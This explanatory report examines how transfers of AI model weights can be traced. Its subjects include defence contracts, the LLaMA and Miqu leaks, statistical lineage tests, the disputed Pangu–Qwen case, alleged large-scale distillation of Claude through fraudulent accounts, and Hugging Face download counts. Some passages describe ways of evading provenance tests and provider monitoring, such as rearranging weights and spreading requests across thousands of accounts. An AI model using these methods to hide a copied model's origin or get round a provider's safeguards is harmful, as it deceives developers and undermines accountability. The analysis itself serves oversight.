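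Calian (2026), an Ottawa defence contractor, announced in May that it would "evaluate and integrate" Cohere's software in controlled defence environments. In the same release, a Cohere executive spoke of moving beyond evaluation into real use, which suggests that real use had not yet begun. A trial could require a temporary copy of the weights on Calian's machines, though the release doesn't specify whether it would. Such a copy would be a transfer even if no soldier ever used the product.

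Governments also announce plans early. France and Germany announced that they intended to work with Mistral and the software company SAP on AI for public administration before either had signed a binding agreement. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reported that they expected binding agreements by mid-2026 and deployment between 2026 and 2030. Readers cannot tell from an announcement with a four-year delivery window which generation of model the customer will receive.

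Other large government deals do not involve supplying a model. In October 2026, the Canadian federal government committed to buying up to 1.6 billion dollars of shares in Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Owning shares gives the government an interest in the company's success but does not put the model weights on a government server.

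### Why other deals stay out of the news

Some governments keep deals secret because an adversary that knows which model an intelligence service relies on can look for inputs that make it fail. If the model is open, the adversary can test those inputs on its own copy. Confidentiality clauses can also bind the supplier, and a small developer that hopes for more government work has good reason to respect them. Outsiders can see no more of a foreign government's secret network than of an American one.

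Buying through contractors can also obscure who supplied the AI. Goussac and Boulanin observe that militaries seldom buy AI separately. It may come as part of a new weapon, an upgrade or software for several systems. The public record of a ship purchase might name the shipbuilder but not the company that made the language model on board. Thales chose to publicise Cohere's part in its navy work, but another contractor might treat its subcontractor's identity as a trade secret.

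The gap may widen in France. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is revising its contract clauses to require weapons makers to build systems to which start-ups and the ministry's AI agency can add their technology. An analyst could then find no model in the original contract for a vehicle or a ship, because somebody would add it years later.

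Embarrassment is harder to document, since a party that avoids it leaves no record, but both sides plausibly have reasons to fear it. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military uses of their models and later lifted the bans, which allowed smaller states to license proprietary models for their armed forces. A company that reversed such a policy may prefer not to advertise each new customer to staff who supported the ban. A ministry that has promised national control over its technology may prefer not to publicise a foreign purchase. LeMagIT reports that the French armed forces can use software from outside Europe, generally for work that is not sensitive and in the military's own protected data centres. Such an installation would be a transfer of weights abroad, and neither party would gain much from announcing it.

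*AI on the Frontline*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes public information on battlefield AI as limited. Its confirmed cases include large American programmes with senior sponsors and dedicated funding. Smaller installations in countries with less press coverage would be easier to miss.

### Errors in counts by country and by supplier

Undelivered deals and unannounced deals tend to occur in different countries, so the errors they cause in a count of announcements do not cancel out. Suppose one country announces five agreements, two of which lead to an installation, while its neighbour makes four installations and announces one. The neighbour has twice as many installations, but a count of announcements puts the first country ahead by five to one. Such a count will tend to overstate installations for an open government with a domestic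 AI company to promote, and understate them for a secretive government that buys abroad.

Cohere's defence agreements also show how one customer can appear in the tracker as several countries. Its partners include two shipbuilders, one German and one South Korean, and a Swedish aircraft maker, all of which were seeking contracts from the Canadian government. The tracker's definition covers a country's defence contractors, so a compiler could list the partnerships under Germany, South Korea and Sweden, even though Canada was the prospective user in each case. Listing them under Canada would better reflect where the weights would probably go, but it would count aircraft and submarines that Canada might never buy.

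Counts by supplier have a different weakness, because agreements vary so much in scope. Cohere's work with Thales Canada, TKMS, Hanwha, Saab and Calian counts as five partnerships. Mistral's framework agreement with the French ministry counts as one, but every branch of the armed forces and three outside institutes can use it, and any of them might receive its own copy of the weights. Ranking by number of deals would put Cohere far ahead, although the public evidence of military use is stronger for Mistral.

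Secondary reports can also assign a contract to the wrong company. Mondaq's *Cohere Joins Forces With Thales Canada To Advance Defence-Focused AI* credits Cohere with two existing contracts with the Royal Canadian Navy. BetaKit reports that Thales Canada holds the operation and maintenance contracts and would use Cohere's services. Thales's announcement supports BetaKit's version, because the new task order went to Thales Canada. The Mondaq article probably attributed Thales Canada's work to Cohere. A compiler who accepted both accounts could record the same work once for Thales and twice for Cohere.

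A correct list of suppliers can change even when no weights move. Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). If regulators approve it, the two suppliers will become one, and Aleph Alpha's existing customers will be counted as the merged company's. A reader comparing totals from before and after the merger could mistake this for rapid growth in Cohere's sales. Recording each installation separately, with the supplier's name at the time, would avoid the problem.

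### What official paperwork can add

Administrative documents can be more useful than press announcements. For example, two offices needed an agreement to manage the French civil trial, and that agreement names Mistral Medium, whereas the announcements of the much larger military contract refer only to Mistral's models. An analyst who searched official records for product names could find installations that a search for "partnership" would miss.

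Different documents help at different stages. A tender appears before the purchase and may require the software to run on the buyer's own machines, which would show that the buyer wants an installation rather than remote access before it has chosen a supplier. An auditor can check invoices and confirm that a delivery took place, but may report only after the model is obsolete. In parliament, a minister asked whether the army "uses" a model can truthfully say yes without revealing who holds the weights, so a member who wants to establish a transfer has to ask where the files are and who controls the machines.

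These documents depend on procurement rules, which France has begun to loosen for military AI. The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) announced in June that the minister, Catherine Vautrin, had designated defence AI an essential security interest. European law therefore allows the ministry to use exceptional purchasing procedures, which she expects to cut some delays from months to weeks. The ministry did not say whether it would still publish notices of these purchases. If the faster procedures skip the public tender, outsiders will lose one of the few records that could show a transfer before the supplier or customer announces it.

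The designation covers AI built into systems that enable the use or suppression of force, so office tools such as translation software seem to remain under the ordinary rules. The public record could become less complete for models in weapons than for models that help staff write documents. A count based on it would then make the French military's use of AI look more administrative than it is.

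## Leaked and copied models: LLaMA, Miqu, Pangu and Kimi K3

A leak produces no tender, contract notice or press release. Outsiders learn of one when the files turn up somewhere public and somebody recognises them. The files are easy to recognise if the uploader uses the model's real name. Otherwise, identifying them may require a lineage test, a statistical or forensic comparison used to assess whether one model's weights derive from another's.

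### Two leaks that reached the public

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model for researchers, in February 2023. According to CyberScoop, the company gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and soon anyone could download the model through various torrents. Someone also filed a request to add a torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Meta spokesperson said the company shares models like LLaMA with researchers to help evaluate them.

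Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described LLaMA as the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak. Members of 4chan claimed to be running it on their own machines. Nobody could count how many people were running it, but the model was easy to identify because the uploader had named it and every approved researcher had a genuine copy for comparison.

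The next model's origin was harder to identify. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. The model's page gave the same prompt format, the layout in which users have to write their requests, as Mistral's. The model also came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on a test called EQ-Bench, and few companies could have built something that good. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning stored at lower numerical precision. Other users suspected that Mistral had covertly released the model, or that an employee or customer had done so without permission.

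Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post on X, which TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a maker recognise its own model. Mensch seems not to have demanded that Hugging Face remove the files, but he left a comment there suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The Decoder reported that in most early tests the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time.

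Mensch's post also revealed an earlier transfer. Mistral had finished the model's main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and had then distributed the model to selected customers. At least one customer, which Mensch did not name, may therefore have held the weights for up to four months before the public learned of the transfer. Without the leak, this licensed copy might never have appeared in any public record.

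Both leaks became visible because someone posted the weights publicly. If the customer's employee had instead given the files to one friend on a portable drive, users would have had no upload to investigate and Mensch would have had no rumour to answer. The watermark would not have helped, because Mistral could only have recognised a copy that it got to examine. A LLaMA researcher could have passed on a copy just as quietly, and a thief would have even more reason to keep the copy secret. The two cases therefore show how quickly the public notices a posted leak, but not what share of leaks are posted.

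### What each lineage test needs

Once files or a suspicious product are public, an investigator can compare them with known models in several ways.

| Comparison | What the tester needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The published hash of each file | Any change to the file, including a change of format |
| Weights | Both complete models, or large parts of them | A holder that keeps the weights private; for some methods, a rearrangement of the weights |
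| Outputs | Permission to send prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and some unrelated models | Heavy retraining, or deliberate changes to the answers |

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. SHA-Index's *The Global Registry of Model Provenance* describes a community project that uses hashes to trace copies on Hugging Face. The project's software reads the hash of each weight file from a tiny accompanying pointer file, so it doesn't need to download the model. It then looks up the hash in an index and treats the matching repository with the earliest date as the original source.

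The date rule works only if the maker uploads first. Mistral had not published the model behind Miqu, so the rule would have credited it to "Miqu Dev". Hashes would not have linked the upload to Mistral's full-precision files either, because quantising a model produces different files. The lack of a matching hash is therefore very weak evidence against copying, although a match is excellent evidence of it.

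### Comparing weights directly

A developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers, which training then adjusts. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same data. But a model that starts from another model's trained weights usually keeps traces of them.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a formal test, which tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two models began from independent random numbers. The tester makes artificial variants of one model that would have been equally likely under that hypothesis. For example, the tester can shuffle a layer's internal units together with their connections, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers.

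If the models are unrelated, the real arrangement should resemble the other model no more than the shuffled ones do. If it resembles the other model more closely than all of 999 shuffled versions do, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated) is 1 in 1,000. In trials on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, the method found every related pair. The p-values are valid whatever data the models were trained on, so shared training data cannot explain a positive result.

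Someone who wanted to hide a copy could rearrange its weights. The same paper therefore offers a second test, which first matches units that respond alike in the two models. This test works even if the weights have been rearranged or the architecture changed, but its p-values are no longer exact.

Other methods need less computing or downloading. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare one pair of weight matrices at a time without running either model, so their test works on a modest computer. It also gives a p-value. The software in *modelDNA* (2026) remotely reads samples of the published files instead of downloading them in full. It reports a positive result as "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from X" and shows each score beside the scores of unrelated models.

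That comparison matters because a raw similarity score can mislead. Some methods feed the same inputs to two models and compare their internal signals using a score called CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that unrelated models can score very high. With 200 inputs and 8,192 values per input, the score reaches 0.976, which is about what chance alone would give. If both sets of signals are random, the expected score is close to d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of values per input. REEF, an earlier lineage test, used 200 inputs. A corrected version of the score removes this bias.

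The main obstacle to tracking transfers, however, is access to the weights. A ministry that runs a stolen model on its own network will not publish the weights for outsiders to examine. If the original is a closed model, only its developer can compare the two, even when the suspected copy is public.

### Comparing answers

An investigator who cannot obtain a model's weights may still be able to query the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' responses to ordinary prompts.

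The tester sends the same T random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and compares the first token (a word or part of a word) each returns. The prompts avoid phrases such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would continue the same way. The test statistic, μ, is the share of prompts on which the two models return the same first token.

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester gives the same prompts to a set of control models. These should resemble the possible parent in purpose and ability but be unrelated to the suspect. The tester measures each control's rate of agreement with the suspect, μᵢ. The null hypothesis for that control is μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the suspect agrees with its possible parent no more often than with the control.

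A z-test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It divides μ − μᵢ by its standard error, √(2p(1 − p)/T), where p is the average of the two rates. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 350, z is about 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.01. With the same agreement rates on only 300 prompts, z falls to about 1.3 and the p-value rises to about 0.10, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis.

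Testing against many controls makes it more likely that at least one result is misleading by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, or 0.005. The next must be at most 0.05/9, and so on until the largest, which must be at most 0.05. The program reports a family tie only if every comparison passes. In the example, the closest control has the largest p-value, 0.01, which is within the 0.05 limit.

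The researchers tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, one of 100 derived models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one of 383 smaller ones. They did not tell the program which parent to suspect. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the ties it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ties (its recall). When they named the suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100 per cent.

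Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall on the smaller models from 56 to 77 per cent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 per cent. With more prompts, the test also picks up faint similarities between models that merely learned from similar data. The 5 per cent limit covers only chance in the choice of prompts, so it is not the probability of a false accusation. The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With just four random controls, precision fell to 55 per cent in the first collection and below 10 per cent in the second, which included specialised medical and coding models.

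These rates are the closest thing to a measured probability of detecting a copied model, but they apply to small models adapted in ordinary ways. Kimi K3 is 700 times as large as the biggest models in the trial. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach. Its program tests for a model unusually similar to the suspect, sets it aside and tests again until none stands out. It returns a set of likely relatives that should include all the true ones at a stated level of confidence. This suits a suspect made by combining several models.

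Output tests can also find holders that no download record would identify. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared the answers of 165 models that companies serve online. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers were as close to those of one of Alibaba's open Qwen models as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. This suggests that the service runs on Qwen's weights, although answers alone cannot show which company's machines hold them.

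The same study shows that heavy retraining can erase a model's resemblance to its parent model. Nvidia openly documents that one of its Nemotron models derives from Llama 3.3, but after heavy retraining the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

False matches are a much bigger problem when an investigator screens many models than when they test one specific suspicion. The test in *One Token Is Enough* has an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent: at one setting, it wrongly accepts 7.3 per cent of false identity claims and wrongly rejects the same share of true ones. The trial had 165 true claims and 27,060 false ones. At that setting, the test would accept about 153 true claims and 1,975 false ones, so more than nine in ten of its matches would be wrong.

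### Did Huawei's Pangu derive from Alibaba's Qwen?

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Such models have many groups of weights and use only some of them for each token. On 4 July an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. The paper lists six authors, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accuser was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

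Huawei allegedly used upcycling, in which a developer builds a larger mixture-of-experts model from a smaller trained one and then trains it further. This would have saved Huawei much of the cost of training, but it would also have undermined the company's claim to have trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared models by their attention matrices, the weights a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Each layer has four of these matrices. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how widely its numbers vary, which gave four curves per model with one point per layer. They then put the curves on a common scale and calculated how closely they correlated between models.

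Pangu's and Qwen's curves correlated at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Across the twelve models in the study, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also looked at models with known parents, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from one of its own smaller models. The descendants' curves remained similar to their parents'.

These checks suggest that a derived model keeps its parent's pattern. The accusation also depends on independent models rarely sharing a pattern, and the evidence for that is weaker. The comparison covered only 12 models, or 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of about 0.9. Several of those Qwen models differ in size, so one is unlikely to be a simple copy of another. Similar designs and training methods might therefore produce a correlation almost as high as Pangu's.

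The paper's p-values don't resolve this, because the usual null hypothesis for a correlation is that it is zero. Most model pairs in the study had correlations well above zero, so rejecting that hypothesis isn't evidence of copying. A more useful null hypothesis would be that the two models started from independent random weights.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It compared several lineage tests on models of independent origin. Two of the tests correctly gave scores near zero, but one, which the paper abbreviates as PDF, gave high scores. PDF is probably the HonestAGI method, which Yoon and colleagues call "parameter distribution fingerprinting". If so, the 0.927 is much weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the same patterns as very stable during training and hard to remove. Both findings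 could be right, because a pattern can survive retraining and still be common to many unrelated models.

HonestAGI also found similar patterns in the two models' feed-forward networks within each layer. But Yoon and colleagues used only one pair of models, both from Alibaba, to show how much independently developed models normally differ in these networks. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen. They explained this difference by guessing that Huawei had given the mismatched tokens new random values.

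According to zhangxinyue, the accuser also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. This is good evidence that Huawei reused the Qwen team's code, but the code that loads and runs a model is separate from the weights, and developers often borrow such code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei acknowledged using industry-standard open-source practices in some of its code, and said it had licensed and marked all such components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The HonestAGI analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survives.

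The public evidence supports the conclusions that Huawei used some of the Qwen team's code and that the two models were similar enough to justify further tests. Neither this evidence nor Huawei's denial establishes whether Huawei copied the weights or trained Pangu from scratch. Since both companies published their weights, any researcher can apply one of the stronger weight tests. Huawei could also release copies of Pangu saved early in training, which should look nothing like Qwen if Pangu started from random numbers.

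Comparing outputs would be less useful for Pangu. Huawei reports training it on 13 trillion tokens, far more training than in the light adaptations that Nikolić and colleagues studied, so a lack of similar answers would not rule out copying.

Even proof of copying would change a record of transfers very little. It would add Huawei to the companies that have downloaded an open-weight model, in this case a modest one from Alibaba. The case is more useful as a warning about evidence. *modelDNA* reports that people argued for days about the 0.927 score on its own, until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models. A compiler who had recorded "Qwen weights at Huawei" on 4 July would have treated an unusual score as a confirmed transfer.

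### Kimi K3 and the charge of imitation

The dispute over Kimi K3 concerns distillation, or training on another model's outputs. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that suspicions arose almost immediately after Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July 2026. In a widely shared screenshot, K3 identified itself as Claude, a model made by the American developer Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

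K3 might give such answers because Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, or because it learned from ordinary web pages, where people post many conversations with Claude. Developers can also train a model to give any name, so these answers are weaker evidence than agreement on thousands of random prompts.

The following week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's leading Claude model, on a large scale. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for this that could switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. One day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government was still investigating whether Chinese models relied on stolen American capabilities. Kratsios cited government-held information,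 which outsiders cannot assess unless the government releases it.

Moonshot denied the accusations, as Antena 3's *CNN* reports. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "entirely unfounded".

In February 2026 Anthropic said Moonshot had used fake accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, The Insider reports. In September Anthropic said Moonshot had sent it almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That is about 56 requests per account, few enough that each account could pass for an ordinary customer.

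OpenAI described a separate campaign in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, the record a model produces while working through a task. The company said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it was unsure whether all the operators were a single actor. It counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". OpenAI reported that nobody had compromised a database.

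The dates make this campaign poor evidence about how Moonshot built K3. Activity began at a low volume on 1 July, and the two days of large spikes came more than a week after Moonshot presented the finished model on 16 July. Material obtained on those two days could have helped to train a later model, but not K3. Anthropic's February figures fit K3's development better, although they do not show which model, if any, Moonshot trained on the material. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, considered it "too early" at the time of K3's launch to judge if Moonshot had trained the model on his company's outputs.

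All these figures come from companies that compete with Moonshot. But those companies have information nobody else has, because only they can see their own account logs, and Anthropic's two reports, seven months apart, describe a similar pattern. Moonshot plausibly collected Claude's outputs on a large scale, but how much those outputs contributed to K3's abilities is much less certain.

The Insider suggested that publishing K3's weights might clarify the model's origin, but it would do so only if Moonshot had copied another model's weights. Anthropic could privately compare K3's weights with Claude's, and a close match would be strong evidence of theft. A model trained on Claude's answers, without copying its weights, would not match.

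The Chinese developer DeepSeek made a family of distilled models by training existing Qwen models on the outputs of its own larger model, R1. *SELF* (2025) measures the distance between two models' weights, and in its tests related models are less than 21 apart and unrelated ones more than 34. One of the distilled models was only 3.4 from the Qwen model it was built from. The test therefore identified Qwen as the source of the weights, but it gave no indication that the model had learned from R1.

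An output test can make the opposite mistake, because a good imitation gives similar answers. If K3 often agreed with Claude, the method of Nikolić and colleagues might report that the models were related even if Moonshot had never held Claude's weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a related problem with a different fingerprint. Among the groups of models it compares, the one with the highest average similarity contains no shared parameters. Compilers therefore need other evidence, such as a posted file or an admission, before they record similar outputs as a transfer of weights.

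The public evidence does not support counting the K3 case as a weight transfer. The allegations describe people sending requests to the American companies' servers and keeping the answers. Neither Kratsios nor the companies allege that Moonshot obtained a copy of Claude or of an OpenAI model.

But leaving K3 out of the register could give Washington false comfort about its lead. The Insider reports that K3 outperformed several leading American models in programming and trailed only the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. If distillation contributed much to that performance, a Chinese company gained much of the benefit of a theft without taking any weights, and a register of stolen models would not show it. The benefit also spreads further than it would after a secret theft, because Moonshot published K3 and anyone who downloads it gets whatever it learned from Claude.

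A compiler could keep these cases in a separate list that records the accused company, the model it allegedly imitated, the dates and number of requests, the accuser's evidence and the company's reply. K3 would need separate entries for OpenAI's campaign and Anthropic's, because the requests came at different times and may have served different models.

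## Published weights: Hugging Face downloads and Chinese military records

Publishing weights leaves a better record than any other way of transferring them. Hugging Face has counted downloads of the models on its site since June 2020. The counts show which models are popular but very little about who has a copy. Some recipients can be identified from their own documents, the best known of which are papers and tenders from Chinese military bodies.

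### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 per cent of the total. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 1.7 billion unique downloads.

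Most of the comparisons also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, an automated test of the vLLM program repeatedly downloads OPT-125M, a very small model.

The paper's main finding is that downloads shifted away from large American companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers received 17.1 per cent of downloads and those from American developers 15.8 per cent. Another 57.6 per cent went to models from unaffiliated users and international online groups, which the researchers did not assign to any country.

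These figures count downloads by the developer's country, so they cannot show which countries received the models. If a bank in Brazil downloads a Qwen model, China's share goes up, even though the new copy is in Brazil.

Some of the study's choices make sense for measuring popularity but would be a problem in a record of transfers. The researchers could safely leave out a model with three downloads because it hardly affects market share, but those downloads might be a company passing a specialised model to three customers. The researchers also included only models that were still public when they collected the data. If a developer had a leaked model taken down, its download history would be missing.

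A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explicitly treats downloads as a measure of relative attention and reuse, and does not claim that they measure how many organisations have deployed a model.

### How a request becomes a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting requests for particular files. By default, it counts requests for config.json, a short text file that describes how the model is built. A large model consists of many files, so counting every file would record one download as dozens.

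The site counts every GET request, which fetches the file, and every HEAD request, which retrieves only details such as its size. A program that checks config.json for changes each morning can therefore add a download a day without fetching the weights. For Kimi K3, the site would count a request for a few kilobytes as a download, although the full model is 1.56 terabytes.

Hugging Face's download counts can also be too low. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that the site did not count a model's downloads through direct links or Hugging Face's own software. The publisher added a dummy configuration file unrelated to the model, and the site counted downloads of that file.

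For models in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file for use on ordinary computers, Hugging Face counts every file downloaded. A user who downloads every file on a page offering the same model at ten levels of precision therefore adds ten downloads.

Most repeated downloads probably come from software. Developers often have a program rebuild their product from scratch and test it after every change, and each test may fetch the model again. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, have added to this traffic. Hugging Face attributes tens of millions of requests to them.

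Hugging Face's download count also misses some copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that an organisation can download a model once, store it on its own network and never use the public version again. Cloud companies may also store a copy and supply it to their customers. People can get the same files from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. An institute in Beijing could therefore install a model on all its servers without adding to the Hugging Face count.

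### What one million downloads could mean

Suppose that a model's page shows one million downloads after a year. The number of organisations holding the weights depends on what produced them:

| What happened | Organisations holding the weights |
|---|---|
| One million organisations each downloaded the model once | 1,000,000 |
| 2,740 organisations each had a server that downloaded it again every day | 2,740 |
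| 2,740 organisations each had a program that requested only the configuration file every day | 0 |
| One million organisations each downloaded it once, and one in ten gave copies to 20 others | 3,000,000 |

Counting only one download per user per day, as Longpre and colleagues did, would not change any of these totals. It removes repeats within a day, but a server that downloads the model every morning still counts 365 times a year.

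The fourth case is unrealistic for a model as large as Kimi K3, because few organisations have the machines to run it. The second is more plausible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, is downloaded more than three million times a month. Three million new organisations or hobbyists are unlikely to obtain such a large model every month.

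Anyone can therefore find out the day on which a developer released a model, but not even roughly how many recipients it has.

### Who can see more than the public

Hugging Face and some publishers have better information. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, an organisation on the most expensive plan can buy a log of every request for its models. Each line gives the time, country, region or city, type of request, and a scrambled code for the user's account, or for the internet address if the user has not logged in. A publisher could remove repeated requests and HEAD requests from the log, then estimate how many different accounts downloaded the weights from each country.

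Even this log would not identify the recipients, because nobody can turn the codes back into names. The country can also be misleading. If an engineer rents a server abroad, the log would normally show the server's location.

A developer can learn more by gating a model, which means requiring users to accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading it. Meta does this with its Llama models. But once an approved user posts a converted copy elsewhere, others can get the model without giving Meta their details. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received more than 22 per cent of downloads of recent models.

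An employer may not know which models its staff have downloaded, because Hugging Face shows an organisation's administrators how many bytes each member has downloaded but not which files. A download of all of Kimi K3 would stand out by volume alone, but a small model would not.

Outsiders can identify one group of holders, the developers who retrain a model and post the result, called a derivative. These developers must have had access to the original weights, so the derivatives counted on Hugging Face show which accounts have probably held a copy. However, one account can post hundreds of models, many owners use pseudonyms, and Hugging Face relies on owners to name the parent model correctly.

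The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models. Constellation Research, quoting the same report, says users added 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives in total. Both totals are far below the number of Qwen downloads, but a derivative is much better evidence than a download that somebody held the weights. An intelligence service that retrained Qwen for its own use would have no reason to post the result, so these totals would not include it.

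### Why the totals disagree

Lambert and Brand keep the most detailed running count of language model downloads. They follow about 1,500 models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and older kinds of text model. By March 2026, they had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. Their organisation now updates these comparisons daily on a free dashboard, described in Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

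A change in method makes the growth in these figures hard to interpret. Until July 2025, Lambert and Brand used historical data with unusual spikes removed. From August 2025, they added downloads from their own daily records without removing spikes. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025, just before the change, and their lead grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million. Some of that growth may come from spikes that the earlier method would have removed. The change affected all countries, so it does not by itself explain why China is ahead.

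Other totals are much higher. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in April that China's open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's figure for the previous month. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a rate that would give about 920 million in six months. Alibaba may have included websites or models that Lambert and Brand exclude, or downloads may have grown quickly after February.

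Rai compares Alibaba's figure with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Google and Meta numbers come from Hugging Face and cover 2026, so they may not measure the same thing as Alibaba's.

Even figures based on the same website can differ greatly. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives Chinese developers 2.7 billion downloads, or 44.2 per cent of the total for popular new models. It cites *Economies of Open Intelligence*, but that paper gives a Chinese share of 17.1 per cent and a total of 2.2 billion downloads for all countries over five years. AI World reports a Chinese share of more than 45 per cent, citing the paper's public dashboard. The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeated downloads by the same user. This probably explains much of the difference in the totals, although the choice of models may also matter.

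The choice of which models to count can even change which company comes first. Interconnects compared its totals with those of CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. OpenAI led CAISI's ranking because CAISI included GPT-2, a 2019 model that automated programs still download in huge numbers. Lambert and Brand leave GPT-2 out of the Interconnects totals.

A forecaster predicting whether downloads of Chinese models will pass some threshold therefore needs to know whose count will be used, because downloads could be far below 2 billion by one count and have passed it long ago by another.

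### How close published weights are to the frontier

Most Hugging Face downloads are of models far too small to be near the frontier. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. One small model that helps software search text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or about 85 every second, a rate that only automated programs could plausibly produce.

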